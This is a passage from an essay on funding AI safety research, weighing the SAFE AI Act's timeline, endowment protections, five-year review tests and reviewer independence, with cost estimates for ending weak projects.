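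Hashim makes a similar complaint about the SAFE AI Act, calling the 18 months before most of it would take effect "a very, very long wait". But the bill's limits on the growth of AI capabilities might also give researchers more time. Research that needs until 2031 is worth most if somebody slows AI down, so a funder who thinks a slowdown is plausible has a reason to keep funding some of it.

### Keeping weak work from settling in

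Protection shields bad research as well as good. People whose salaries are safe can pursue a failing idea for years, and a protected institution tends to acquire supporters who will defend it whatever it produces. Wallsten worries particularly that researchers will drift from the questions that matter towards ones they can answer easily.

He proposes that the founders revise or abandon his design if, after five years, its research has not informed any policy decision, regulation or company decision. Outside reviewers would judge this, and they should have no stake in the institute's survival or in winning the next review contract. A single example is a low standard, given that the institute would by then have spent between $35 million and $47 million on his timetable.

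The same test could be too demanding for theoretical research, because a sound ten-year programme in mathematics might have influenced nothing by year five. Reviewers could instead ask whether anyone outside the team uses its results, and whether commercial AI systems could now do the work.

An irrevocable endowment makes any such test hard to enforce, because the trustees would have to vote to close their own institute. The founders could address this by naming, in the trust's legal documents, another charity to receive the money if the reviewers recommended closure. Laws can have a similar check. Obernolte's bill authorises money only until 2032, which gives Congress a natural date to review the funding.

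A team with several funders gets several independent reviews only if each funder assesses the work itself. FAR.AI describes its funding as a strong vote of confidence in its research. If the later funders relied mainly on the first one's judgement, the five commitments are little more evidence of the research's quality than one would be.

Reviews save the most money when the funder can act on them without breaking up good teams by surprise. Suppose a funder supports ten projects like the one above, and three look weak after two years. If it has irrevocably prepaid all ten, it will spend another $27 million on the weak ones. If it can end them with a year's notice, it will spend $9 million and save $18 million, more than enough to start another five-year project.

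Finding the reviewers may be the hardest part. In a small field with one dominant funder, most qualified people have a stake in the outcome. Specialists from neighbouring fields, such as software verification, would be more independent, but they would need time to learn why a problem matters for AI.
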